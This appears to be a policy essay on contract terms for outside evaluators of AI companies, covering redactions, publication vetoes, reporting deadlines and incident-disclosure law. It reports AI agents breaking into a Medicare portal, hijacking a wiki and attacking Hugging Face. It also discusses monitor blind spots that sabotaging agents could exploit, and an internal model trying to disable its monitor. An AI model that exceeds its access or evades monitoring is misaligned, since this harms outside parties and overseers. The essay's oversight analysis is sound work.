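> The monitor flagged 36 of the 40 sabotage attempts we planted in sessions it reads, and none of the 20 we planted in sessions it does not read. [Redaction 7, security: which sessions the monitor does not read, and how an agent could identify them.] We conclude that the monitor would probably miss a serious sabotage attempt in an important part of the company's systems.

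The log at the end of the report would explain the seventh redaction in more detail:

| Question | Entry for redaction 7 |
|---|---|
| What harm does the company expect? | An agent that read the passage could choose sessions where the monitor would not see it |
| Does the removal affect the conclusion? | The conclusion is the same but less specific |
| Can readers check the conclusion? | Partly; they have the test results but cannot judge how important the unread sessions are |
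| How did the evaluator respond? | Accepted a narrower cut and rewrote the conclusion |
| When does the redaction end? | When the company fixes the gap, or after 90 days |

The company could object that attackers can still learn from the marked version that the monitor doesn't read every session. That is a real drawback, but a cautious attacker would probably assume this already and would still need to know where the gap is. If the company can fix the monitor within two weeks, the evaluator could reasonably hold back the whole finding until then. After the redaction ends, the evaluator should publish the original passage so that readers can compare it with the log and judge whether the evaluator described the removal honestly.

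## Control of the published report

Some contracts let the company decide whether the report is published at all, so an evaluator could win every argument over redactions and still publish nothing. In September 2026, Reuters reports, Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Neither phrase specifies what a company may do once it has a draft.

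### Four powers over a draft

Suppose a draft includes the sentence "Staff did not follow up 12 of the monitor's 30 most serious alerts." A right to comment lets the company argue that the alerts were less serious than they look, but the evaluator can disagree and leave the sentence unchanged. A right to correct facts lets the company produce records showing that an engineer dealt with two of the alerts by phone, and the evaluator then has to check the records and change 12 to 10. A right to redact lets the company remove the name of the system that raised the alerts, if the contract's grounds for redaction cover it. A right to approve release lets the company keep the whole report from the public without disputing any of it.

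Of these powers, only approval gives the company a veto. A company that can comment, correct and redact may weaken the report, but the evaluator can still publish it over the company's objections, provided the contract sets a deadline for the company's review.

| Power | Who has the last word | What the company can do if there is no deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | The evaluator | Never send its comments |
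| Correct facts | The evaluator, after checking the company's evidence | Promise records and not supply them |
| Redact | The company or a neutral expert, within agreed grounds | Never finish its list of requests |
| Approve release | The company | Withhold approval, as it could anyway |

A contract might let the evaluator publish "once the Company has completed its review". The company could then block the report by leaving the review unfinished. Without a refusal, the evaluator would have no decision to appeal. The company could also demand a full new review of every revised draft, even if it had requested the changes.

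Even a temporary delay can do a lot of damage, because AI companies change their systems so often. METR and Redwood finished their review of OpenAI's monitoring on 11 August and published their summary on 22 October. By then, as CNA makes clear, they were describing the system as it had been three months earlier, and OpenAI had already been expanding it during the review. It is unclear how much of that time OpenAI spent reviewing the text. OpenAI can respond quickly, as it did when it sent feedback on the second draft of the Hugging Face report within five days. But a company may have reasons to be slow. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and dozens of other incidents, and a company in that position would probably prefer a critical report to appear after the trial.

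Comments can change a report even when the evaluator is free to ignore them. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood told readers they had edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of the Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. Some of those edits presumably improved the report, since OpenAI's staff know their own systems. But emphasis affects what journalists put in their first paragraph, and readers can't see what the draft emphasised. The evaluator could keep the draft it sent to the company and publish a short list of the substantive changes it made at the company's request.

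### The October negotiations

On 5 October, about three weeks after their public statements, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, so it may describe some of them. It said that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learned how its models operate and established a working relationship.

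OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The summer review of its monitoring was an exception.

OpenAI's denial and the sources' account could both be true. Under a consent clause like the one in the existing contract that Reuters saw, a company can block nearly everything in a report without needing to approve the full text, if "confidential" covers most of what an evaluator learns. Outsiders can read the terms that followed the talks, but they can't establish exactly what each company asked for, because the talks were private and the sources were unnamed.

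Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October, the day after METR publicly called for timely publication and openness about redactions. CNA reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices, but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question those redactions in public without revealing the missing text. Evaluators in Anthropic's middle tier will have similar publication rights but less access, while those in the lowest tier need approval to publish. The terms are good for METR and much better than those Reuters' sources described ten days earlier.

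Anthropic has a reasonable argument for treating new evaluators differently. A team that doesn't know its systems might mistake a test environment for a live one and publish a false alarm, which would embarrass both the team and Anthropic. But a right to correct facts with evidence would prevent most such mistakes. Requiring Anthropic's approval also lets it block accurate reports. New evaluators also have the most reason to please their host, because they have the least reputation to fall back on if it drops them.

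It is also unclear when an evaluator stops being new. SecureBio is still in the lowest tier, even though it had already published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. Anthropic has said only that it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review. If a company insists on a probation period, the contract should end it after one report or six months, whichever comes first. Any report from that period should state on its first page that the company approved it.

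### OpenAI's earlier approval clause

In November 2025, OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with testers that include a right to approve publications. The clause lets testers use their work for non-commercial research if they submit it for "review and approval in writing" before any publication. OpenAI says in the accompanying post that it reviews and approves publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause does not limit its approval to those grounds. OpenAI may well have used this power only for the purposes it describes. But a tester whose report it rejected for some other reason could not have used the clause to challenge the decision.

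The definitions strengthen the clause further. Confidential information includes anything the tester creates or discovers by using a non-public model, so the tester's own results become OpenAI's confidential information. Non-public models include "versions and snapshots" that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. A tester who finds deception in an early checkpoint therefore can't publish the result freely when the finished model comes out, because the checkpoint is still unreleased.

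One extract exempts non-commercial research on versions that anyone can use, but an embedded evaluator is there to study what the public can't. Another provision is more helpful because it ends confidentiality two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. Two years is far too long to wait to publish a warning about a current model, but the provision would let researchers write an honest history afterward.

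Outside findings can also reach the public through the company's own documents. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies on safety practices, that it reports assessors' findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the safety documents published with new models. These passages are best read as the company's summary of the assessors' work, because the company decides what is relevant.

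### Limits other than redactions

Transluce has editorial control of its report on OpenAI, and OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information. A separate rule bars Transluce from publishing any results related to internal-only models, even though it will have access to at least one. The rule applies even if the details are harmless and the results are reassuring.

This restriction is significant because internal models have caused some of the most serious problems. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Under Transluce's rule, METR couldn't have published most of what it learned about those agents.

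OpenAI has some reason to protect unreleased models, since rivals could learn from a detailed assessment what the company is working on and how good it is. It could protect most of this information by redacting the model's name, size and capabilities. An evaluator could still report that "an internal model tried to disable its monitor in 9 of 200 sessions" without helping a competitor much. If a company won't accept this, the contract should at least let the evaluator publish the results once the company releases the model, stops using it, or has used it internally for six months. Transluce's published terms have no such date.

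Apollo Research faces a different limit at OpenAI. It can publish what employees tell it only with an attestation or independent proof. For example, if an engineer said that a monitor was switched off for a weekend in October, Apollo could look for a gap in the monitor's alerts and publish what it found. But if its agreed access didn't cover that weekend, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account.

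Apollo's right to report a refusal puts some pressure on OpenAI to answer. An attestation can also be better evidence than the original conversation, because a company has much more to lose by signing a false statement than an engineer does by misremembering what happened.

However, the request may expose the person who talked. OpenAI told NPR that it has a process for giving assessors statements about things they have learned informally, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can mostly speak only to staff OpenAI has approved, so a manager asked about that October weekend may be able to guess who mentioned it. Employees have recent reason to worry about this, because OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR, ostensibly for inappropriately sharing information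 during an outside collaboration, as thezvi notes.

Before they interview anyone, evaluators could ask for many attestations at once, using a standard list of questions that doesn't point to any employee. METR did something like this in its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, when it asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. But METR could not publish Anthropic's answers with its review, so readers had no way to hold the company to them. The contract should make attestations public by default, subject to the ordinary redaction rules.

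### How silent removals weaken a clean report

An invented example with round numbers shows how much a veto can cost readers. Suppose evaluators examine 1,000 AI systems, of which 300 have a serious problem. The evaluators detect 80 percent of the problems and never raise a false alarm. They find 240 problems and miss 60, so they write 760 clean reports, including the 60 that are wrong. A reader who sees a clean report can work out the chance that the system has a serious problem anyway:

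60 ÷ (700 + 60) ≈ 8 percent

Before reading the report, the reader would have put the chance at 30 percent, so the report is very informative. Now suppose the companies silently remove three in four of the adverse findings. Another 180 reports look clean, and every one of those systems has a serious problem:

(60 + 180) ÷ (700 + 60 + 180) ≈ 26 percent

The evaluators have done the same work, but a clean report now barely changes what the reader should think. Readers who don't know about the removals will still believe the figure is 8 percent. If the companies have to mark each removal, the 180 reports no longer look clean.

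| | No removals | Silent removals | Marked removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that look clean | 760 | 940 | 760 |
| Systems with a serious problem among them | 60 | 240 | 60 |
| Chance of a serious problem after a clean report | 8% | 26% | 8% |

Marking removals restores the original figure, even though the public still can't read the removed findings. It also helps companies that have nothing to hide, because when removals are unmarked, a well-informed reader has to suspect every clean report, including the 700 that are completely accurate.

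In practice, companies will redact harmless information too. If a fifth of the 760 clean reports also carried a mark, 332 reports would be marked, and 192 of the systems they cover, or 58 percent, would have a serious problem. A mark would then be a strong warning but not proof. A system whose clean report had no mark would still have an 8 percent chance of a serious problem.

Nobody has measured the real rates, and a company might suppress far fewer than three in four adverse findings. But even if it silently removed only one in four, the chance of a serious problem after a clean report would rise from 8 to about 15 percent.

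When a company blocks a whole report, readers will notice that it is missing only if they know the evaluation took place. In that case the missing report is itself a warning, and readers can still trust the clean reports that do appear. The parties should therefore announce each engagement before it starts and say roughly when they expect to publish.

The rule on Transluce's results for internal-only models is less misleading than selective removal, because OpenAI imposed it before anyone knew the results. It leaves readers knowing little about those models, but it doesn't make the models look safer than they are. However, readers may wrongly assume that a clean report on the released models also covers the internal ones.

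Poor access can weaken a clean report as much as censorship does. If an evaluator can detect only 20 percent of problems, a clean report would also leave readers with a 26 percent chance that a problem exists. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, told EconoTimes that Apollo's limited access could prevent it from reaching a definitive result. Apollo's reports will list the questions it couldn't assess. Without that list, OpenAI could present "we found no subversion" as good news even if Apollo had little chance of finding any.

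### Publication clauses in clinical trials

Medical researchers have much more experience than AI evaluators with companies controlling what they publish, because drug companies often pay university doctors to test their products. *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006) compared the protocols of 44 trials, which ethics committees in Copenhagen had approved in 1994 and 1995, with the articles published about them. Forty of the protocols restricted publication rights. In 22 of them, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the articles mentioned the restrictions.

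*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) found a similar pattern in a larger sample of 647 protocols for randomised trials with industry involvement, approved by six ethics committees between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned a publication agreement, and 393 of the 456 gave the company the right to disapprove or at least review manuscripts. Only 39 set no constraints, and the rest referred to separate documents that the researchers couldn't obtain.

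Researchers had published 268 of the 432 trials with readable agreements, and 197 of those publications did not report the agreement. In 25 cases, statements in the publication suggested that the authors had been unrestricted, but 18 of the corresponding protocols contained constraints.

The two studies show that these clauses were common and that readers rarely heard about them, but not how often companies used the clauses or whether any trial's conclusions changed as a result. Kasenda and colleagues counted rights to review together with rights to disapprove, although only a right to disapprove is a veto. Their 164 unpublished trials don't establish that sponsors blocked publication, since trials go unpublished for many other reasons, such as failing to recruit enough patients. Gøtzsche and colleagues looked only at trials that had led to articles, so they would have missed any that a sponsor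 had blocked completely.

Sponsors have used such clauses on occasion. In the late 1980s the manufacturer of Synthroid, a thyroid drug, paid Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with cheaper alternatives. Her contract barred publication without the company's written consent. Dong found that the drugs were equivalent. In January 1995 she withdrew her article shortly before a leading medical journal was due to print it, because the company had threatened legal action. It appeared in 1997. We can't judge from one case how common this was, but it shows that even a researcher with a finished, peer-reviewed result may be unable to resist a clause she signed years earlier.

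AI evaluators have so far been more open about their contracts than the researchers in those medical trials were. Transluce published its main terms before starting work, and Apollo Research secured the right to explain its conditions publicly, which it calls an essential part of the pilot. Most of the medical researchers didn't volunteer this information, which suggests that contracts should require its disclosure.

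### How long a company may hold a report

Companies already accept time limits when outsiders find flaws in their software, though these limits are often loose. In 2023, OpenAI asked people who reported security flaws to keep the details confidential until its security team authorised their release. It aimed to give authorisation within 90 days, but a researcher who had heard nothing by then still had no permission to publish under its policy at the time.

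OpenAI gives itself more freedom when it finds flaws in other people's software. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, OpenAI does "not commit to strict publication timelines" and may disclose a flaw without the vendor's consent in some circumstances, such as when there is credible evidence that someone is already exploiting it. This is sensible, because the finder may know of a danger that the vendor would prefer to keep quiet. An embedded evaluator could reasonably ask OpenAI for similar freedom.

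A review of the whole report needs much less than 90 days, which is more than twice the length of Transluce's entire six-week pilot. Fifteen working days should give a company time to check a long technical report, and five should be enough for an urgent report on an incident. The company may have only one qualified reviewer, who could be on holiday, so the evaluator should tell the company about ten days ahead when the draft will arrive.

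### A publication clause

The clause below would give the company time to protect its secrets without giving it a veto:

> 1. The Evaluator decides the report's methods, conclusions, wording and date of release. The report does not need the Company's approval.
> 2. The Company has 15 working days to review the draft, or five if the report concerns an incident. It may comment, send corrections with evidence, and request redactions on the grounds listed in this contract. The Evaluator will correct proven errors of fact.
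> 3. When the review period ends, the Evaluator may publish, whether or not the Company has replied. If the parties still dispute a redaction, the Evaluator may publish the rest of the report and mark the disputed passage.
> 4. A revised draft does not start a new review period. If it contains non-public information that was not in the first draft, the Company has three working days to review that information.
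> 5. If a passage would help someone exploit a security flaw, the Evaluator will withhold it until the Company fixes the flaw or until 90 days after the Company receives the draft, whichever comes first. The Company may extend the 90 days once, by up to 30 days, if it shows that a fix is under way. The Evaluator may publish the rest of the report on time.
> 6. These rules also apply to results about models that the Company uses only internally.
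> 7. If the Evaluator asks the Company to confirm something it learned from staff, the Company will reply within five working days. The Evaluator may publish the reply, subject to the redaction rules, or state that it received none.
> 8. The Evaluator may publish these terms at any time and say what it could not see, test or publish. It will print a reply from the Company of up to 500 words with its report.
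> 9. These rights and duties remain in force after the engagement ends, whoever ends it and for whatever reason.

For a report that the company considers unfair, the printed reply in paragraph 8 is a better remedy than an approval right, which would let the company settle the argument in private. If Anthropic thinks a new evaluator has misunderstood its systems, it can explain why alongside the report, and readers can decide who is right.

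Paragraph 5 needs an exception for flaws that someone is already exploiting. In those cases, secrecy protects the company more than its users, who may need to take precautions at once. The evaluator should be free to publish a warning without the technical details.

No clause can stop a company from asking a court to block a report, as the manufacturer of Synthroid threatened to do. But paragraphs 1 and 3 would make such a case harder to win, and the company would usually have to argue it in public. That should discourage companies from suing over a report that is merely embarrassing.

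Companies will probably resist paragraph 6 more than any other. An evaluator with little bargaining power could offer to delay publishing its results on internal-only models by six months. It should refuse a permanent ban unless it may at least publish how many of these models it tested and whether it found a serious problem in any of them.

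## Who must be told of a finding, and how fast

Even under good publication terms, an evaluator's report may come out months after the most urgent finding in it. The engineers responsible may need to know the same day, and the board or a government office within the week. The published terms of current engagements contain few rules about whom to tell or how soon.

### Rights to report and duties to report

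A right to report lets the evaluator tell somebody about a finding without the company's permission, while a duty requires the evaluator to tell them even if it would rather keep quiet. Evaluators usually ask for rights, but a right is of limited use to an evaluator that hopes to be invited back, because managers may resent a warning it could have chosen not to send. An evaluator with a duty can explain that the contract required it to send the warning.

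Too many reporting duties would also do harm. Engineers would stop talking freely if every remark led to a formal notice, and a board that received 40 notices a month would stop reading them. The contract should therefore require reports only of serious findings and give the evaluator a broad right to report the rest.

The company needs separate and heavier duties because it controls the systems and can usually find out which outsiders its models have affected, while the evaluator may have seen only a small part of an incident. American securities law divides this kind of work well. Under section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, an auditor who finds a likely illegal act must tell management and make sure the board's audit committee knows. If the act is material and the company fails to deal with it, the auditor reports to the full board, which has one business day to inform the SEC and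 send the auditor a copy of its notice. If no copy arrives, the auditor must send the SEC its own report within another business day, even if it resigns.

An AI contract could similarly require the company to report first, and the evaluator to report if the company misses its deadline. The table gives deadlines that seem defensible for each recipient.

| Recipient | Trigger | Who must report | Deadline |
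|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible team | A flaw the team can fix | Evaluator | Same day if the flaw is dangerous now; otherwise five working days |
| Senior management | A serious flaw, or no response from the team | Evaluator | 24 hours |
| Board's safety committee | A finding that undermines the case for releasing or using a model, or inaction by management | Evaluator | 72 hours |
| Public authority | A serious incident, or a danger to life | Company; the evaluator if the company misses the deadline | 72 hours from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in danger |
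| Injured outside party | A model entered its systems, took its data or caused damage | Company; the evaluator if the company misses the deadline | At once if the way in is still open; otherwise 72 hours from discovery |
| The public | An incident that affected outsiders, or a serious failure of internal controls | Company | A short notice within 30 days of discovery |

"Discovery" should mean the moment an employee or the evaluator first has good reason to think the incident happened. If the reporting period starts only when the company has confirmed every detail, a slow investigation postpones the deadline. A written notice from the evaluator gives both sides a date they can't easily dispute.

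### The responsible team and senior management

The first notice should go to the people who can fix the problem. It should describe what the evaluator saw, which systems the problem affects, how to reproduce it and how sure the evaluator is. The evaluator should send it the same day, even if it is rough, because a polished memo a week later would be less useful.

The evaluator may have a good reason to delay its report if it is still testing the flaw. If it tells the monitoring team about a gap after planting 10 of 60 fake attacks, the team may close the gap and spoil the measurement. Five working days should be enough to finish most such tests, but the evaluator shouldn't wait at all if real agents could already be using the gap. It should also report to someone other than the responsible team if that team may have hidden the problem.

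OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal obligations, refers to an internal plan for responding to AI safety incidents, including those that outsiders discover. OpenAI lists automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press among the possible sources of a report, but not embedded evaluators. The list is not exhaustive, so the omission may not matter in practice. Still, the contract should state that a notice from the evaluator is automatically handled under the plan, so that nobody has to decide whether it qualifies.

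A serious finding should also reach a named executive with the power to pause the model. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership accepts or rejects them. A notice sent only to the advisory group would therefore reach people who can't make the decision. The executive needs about a page explaining the finding, the worst plausible result and what the company could do now. The executive should reply in writing within two working days, giving a decision and a date for any fix.

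### What OpenAI's board committee can do

Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is the clearest public example of a reporting route that bypasses management. It matters particularly for results about internal-only models, which Transluce can't publish, because the committee may be the only group outside OpenAI's management and staff to see them.

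According to OpenAI's 2024 *Update on safety and security practices*, company leaders brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases, and the committee can join the full board in delaying a release until OpenAI has dealt with its concerns. When Delaware's attorney general approved OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, she said the committee could require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release. Transluce's report gives the committee a source of information other than the executives whose decisions it reviews.

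The committee's power over internal models is less obvious. It can halt a release, but that doesn't affect a model OpenAI never planned to release, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Its power to require safety measures may cover internal use, but the public descriptions don't make this clear. The committee also oversees management's decisions rather than running the company day to day, so notifying it can't replace quickly warning an executive.

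The committee is also not a public authority, so telling it about an incident doesn't satisfy a law that requires OpenAI to report the incident to a state. Transluce's published terms set no deadline for delivering its findings and don't require the committee to respond. The committee could therefore receive a serious warning after OpenAI has released the model, or receive it in time and do nothing.

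A contract could require the evaluator to notify the committee within 72 hours of any finding that undermines the company's case for releasing or using a model. The notice should include any reply from management and state which decision the evaluator thinks the committee needs to reconsider. The committee should acknowledge the notice within two working days and give the evaluator its decision within ten. Because the evaluator may be wrong, the committee should be free to disagree, but it should have to record its reasons.

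For models sold in Europe, the directors of OpenAI Ireland also need to be told of the finding, because OpenAI's framework makes them responsible for overseeing serious AI risks under European rules. They might not learn of it if it goes only to the Foundation's committee in America.

### A public authority

Unlike a board, a government office can warn other companies, look for the same attack elsewhere and order a developer to act. It needs to know which model was involved, what happened, whether the danger continues, and what the company still doesn't know. It rarely needs to know how the company trained the model, so most early notices would not have to include valuable secrets.

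A limit of 72 hours gives a company time to check that an incident is real, but not to finish investigating it. Companies have the same limit under European data-protection law for notifying regulators of a leak of personal data, and can supply missing details later. American nuclear plants must report a declared emergency to the NRC within an hour, and many lesser events within four or eight hours, under 10 CFR 50.72. AI companies would find those deadlines difficult to meet because they may have to read thousands of transcripts to understand what an agent did, but they could send a short, incomplete notice within three days.

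When an authority first asks for records two months after an attack, it depends heavily on what the company kept and is willing to hand over, as California's experience shows. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September into the July attack on Hugging Face and later issued a subpoena. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and no court has tested the allegations.

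The contract should therefore let the evaluator contact a public authority at any time, and answer its lawful questions, without asking the company first. The evaluator should normally tell the company at the same time, unless this would put somebody in danger or help someone destroy evidence. The evaluator should be required to report only if the company misses its own reporting deadline. Otherwise, an authority could receive two conflicting reports about the same incident on the same day, before either side has checked the facts.

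### An injured outside party and the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending as part of an internal test. The agent reached non-public files, but OpenAI and the Australian government found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

The timeline below uses Australian Eastern Standard Time. The breach happened early on 19 June, when it was still 18 June in California. Most of the dates come from government messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The dates of the technical briefing and public announcement come from KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

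| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal between about 4 and 5 am | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours later | 84 |
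| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells Australia's signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes the breach public | 97 |

OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. This can't justify 29 days of silence, because an early notice could have said that an agent seemed to have entered the portal and that OpenAI was still checking what it had done. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted this at a parliamentary hearing in October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian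 inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him as saying "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

If OpenAI had been under a 72-hour duty running from discovery, it would have had to notify Services Australia by 15 August at the latest, 26 days before it did. If the agency had then taken as long to respond as it did in September, the portal would have gone offline around 20 August instead of 15 September. Between those dates, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

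A reporting duty that starts with discovery would not have shortened the longest delay in the case, the 54 days before OpenAI's security team recorded the breach. OpenAI found the breach only while reviewing billions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. Such a duty also gives a careless company a reason not to look. A contract should also set a deadline for checking the logs of any agent that can reach the internet, perhaps 14 days after each run, and let the evaluator test a sample of those checks.

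A deadline would not have got the message to the right person either. OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, which the agency checked once a day and which attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The agency took another five days to confirm the flaw and shut the portal, and at first rated the incident as low impact. It didn't inform the AI Safety Institute until a minister's adviser asked whether anyone had. Some of this delay was the government's fault. A company that has broken into a public body's systems should phone that body's security team, copy the national cybersecurity agency, and keep trying until somebody acknowledges the warning.

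OpenAI did better on the content of its email. It explained how the model had made the server carry out instructions without a password, and what the model had read and written there. It also offered evidence and a briefing. An injured party needs this detail to fix the vulnerability and check for other intruders. But officials weren't confident that they knew what the agent had done until the briefing 12 days later, so the first notice should offer a call within a day.

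METR's staff were at OpenAI on 15 and 16 August, shortly after the security team had recorded the Medicare breach. But their investigation of Hugging Face only covered events from 26 June, and the Medicare breach had happened a week earlier. Companies should have to tell any evaluator on site about a newly discovered incident that affected outsiders, even if it is outside the agreed scope. The evaluator could then ask whether the company had warned the injured party, and warn that party directly if the deadline passed. It should first check that the company's message didn't go to the wrong inbox.

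### Telling the public about an incident

In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* announced deadlines for disclosing misbehaviour by the company's models. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. It set no timetable for complex cases, including those in which it may have to notify a third party. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice of complex cases "as soon as possible".

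The deadlines are therefore weakest for incidents that hurt somebody outside the company. Waiting is sometimes justified in these cases, because an early announcement could lead attackers to a security hole the victim hasn't closed. A security official at Services Australia wanted OpenAI to agree not to announce the Medicare breach without mutual consent. But a victim may also want secrecy because it is embarrassed, and it shouldn't be able to delay the news forever. A short public notice within 30 days could state that an incident happened and how serious it was, but leave out the victim's name and the technical details if they are still dangerous.

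The trigger for the company's notice shouldn't depend on whether the company calls an event a security incident. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring. OpenAI officials knew but didn't disclose it, and the company later explained that it hadn't amounted to a security incident. A broader trigger, such as a model changing an outsider's website without permission, would have required OpenAI to report it. AI companies have often disclosed such escapes weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The company's notice is separate from the evaluator's report, which the publication clause covers.

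### What the law already requires

The main laws put the duty to report incidents on the developer. They give an outside evaluator only patchy protection.

| Law | What it does | Does it cover an outside evaluator? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Requires incident reports to the state and protects certain employees who raise concerns | It may report through the state's public channel, but has no duty to do so and no protection as an employee |
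| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Requires large developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours | It puts no reporting duty on the evaluator |
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires an annual outside check of large developers' compliance | Only if the developer hires it to do that check |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a state registry of AI auditors | Only if its work counts as an AI audit |
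| California SB 813 | Sets up a framework for independent verification organisations | Only if it becomes one |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents | No reporting duty, but EU whistleblower law may protect its staff |
| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Protects people who confidentially give trade secrets to American officials to report a suspected crime or other breach of law | Yes, as individuals |

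Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The narrow definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries resulting from stolen model weights or a loss of control. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach would probably not qualify, since it injured nobody and may not have involved that kind of deception.

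SB 53 also requires large developers to send the same office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. An embedded evaluator could check those summaries against what it has seen. The state exempts these summaries and developers' incident reports from its public-records law, which should reduce companies' fear that competitors will see confidential reports.

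The whistleblower rules in SB 53 protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain managers and colleagues. Embedded evaluators such as METR and Apollo are not on this list, so an OpenAI employee who took the same concern to one of them would need protection from another law or from the contract.

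New York's shorter deadline may be less strict than it seems. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office said the 72 hours run from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred. If a company can delay that determination by continuing to investigate, it can also delay its report. New York's general whistleblower law protects some individual contractors, but probably not the staff of a nonprofit that visits a company to examine it.

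Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 in September 2026, and both Anthropic and OpenAI supported them. CNBC (2026) describes verification organisations as groups that a government licenses to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Before signing a contract, an embedded evaluator should check whether its work falls under either law, since a private agreement can't cancel a duty under state law. The same applies if a developer also asks it to do the Illinois audit.

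Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice, which companies can sign to help show compliance, sets exact deadlines. A first report is due within two days of learning that a model was involved in serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI says its framework, which includes these European duties, covers internal models only "in some cases", which could leave out some of the models whose agents have caused trouble.

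Article 87 of the EU AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive protects some people who work for contractors, which could help an evaluator's staff in Europe. A METR employee in San Francisco would have more trouble relying on it.

The federal trade-secret immunity is the most useful of these laws to an evaluator. It protects an individual who gives a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. Companies must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements with employees and individual contractors, or they cannot claim extra damages or legal fees from them.

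But the immunity has large gaps. It doesn't apply when an evaluator discovers that a model is dangerous but doesn't suspect that anyone has broken the law. It also wouldn't have applied to telling the Australian government about the Medicare breach, because the only officials it covers are American. It protects individuals from claims under trade-secret law, but doesn't stop a company from ending an evaluator's access or refusing to work with that evaluator again. A contract that explicitly permits reports to authorities and injured parties in any country would cover these cases.

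### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October 2026. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation. He says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

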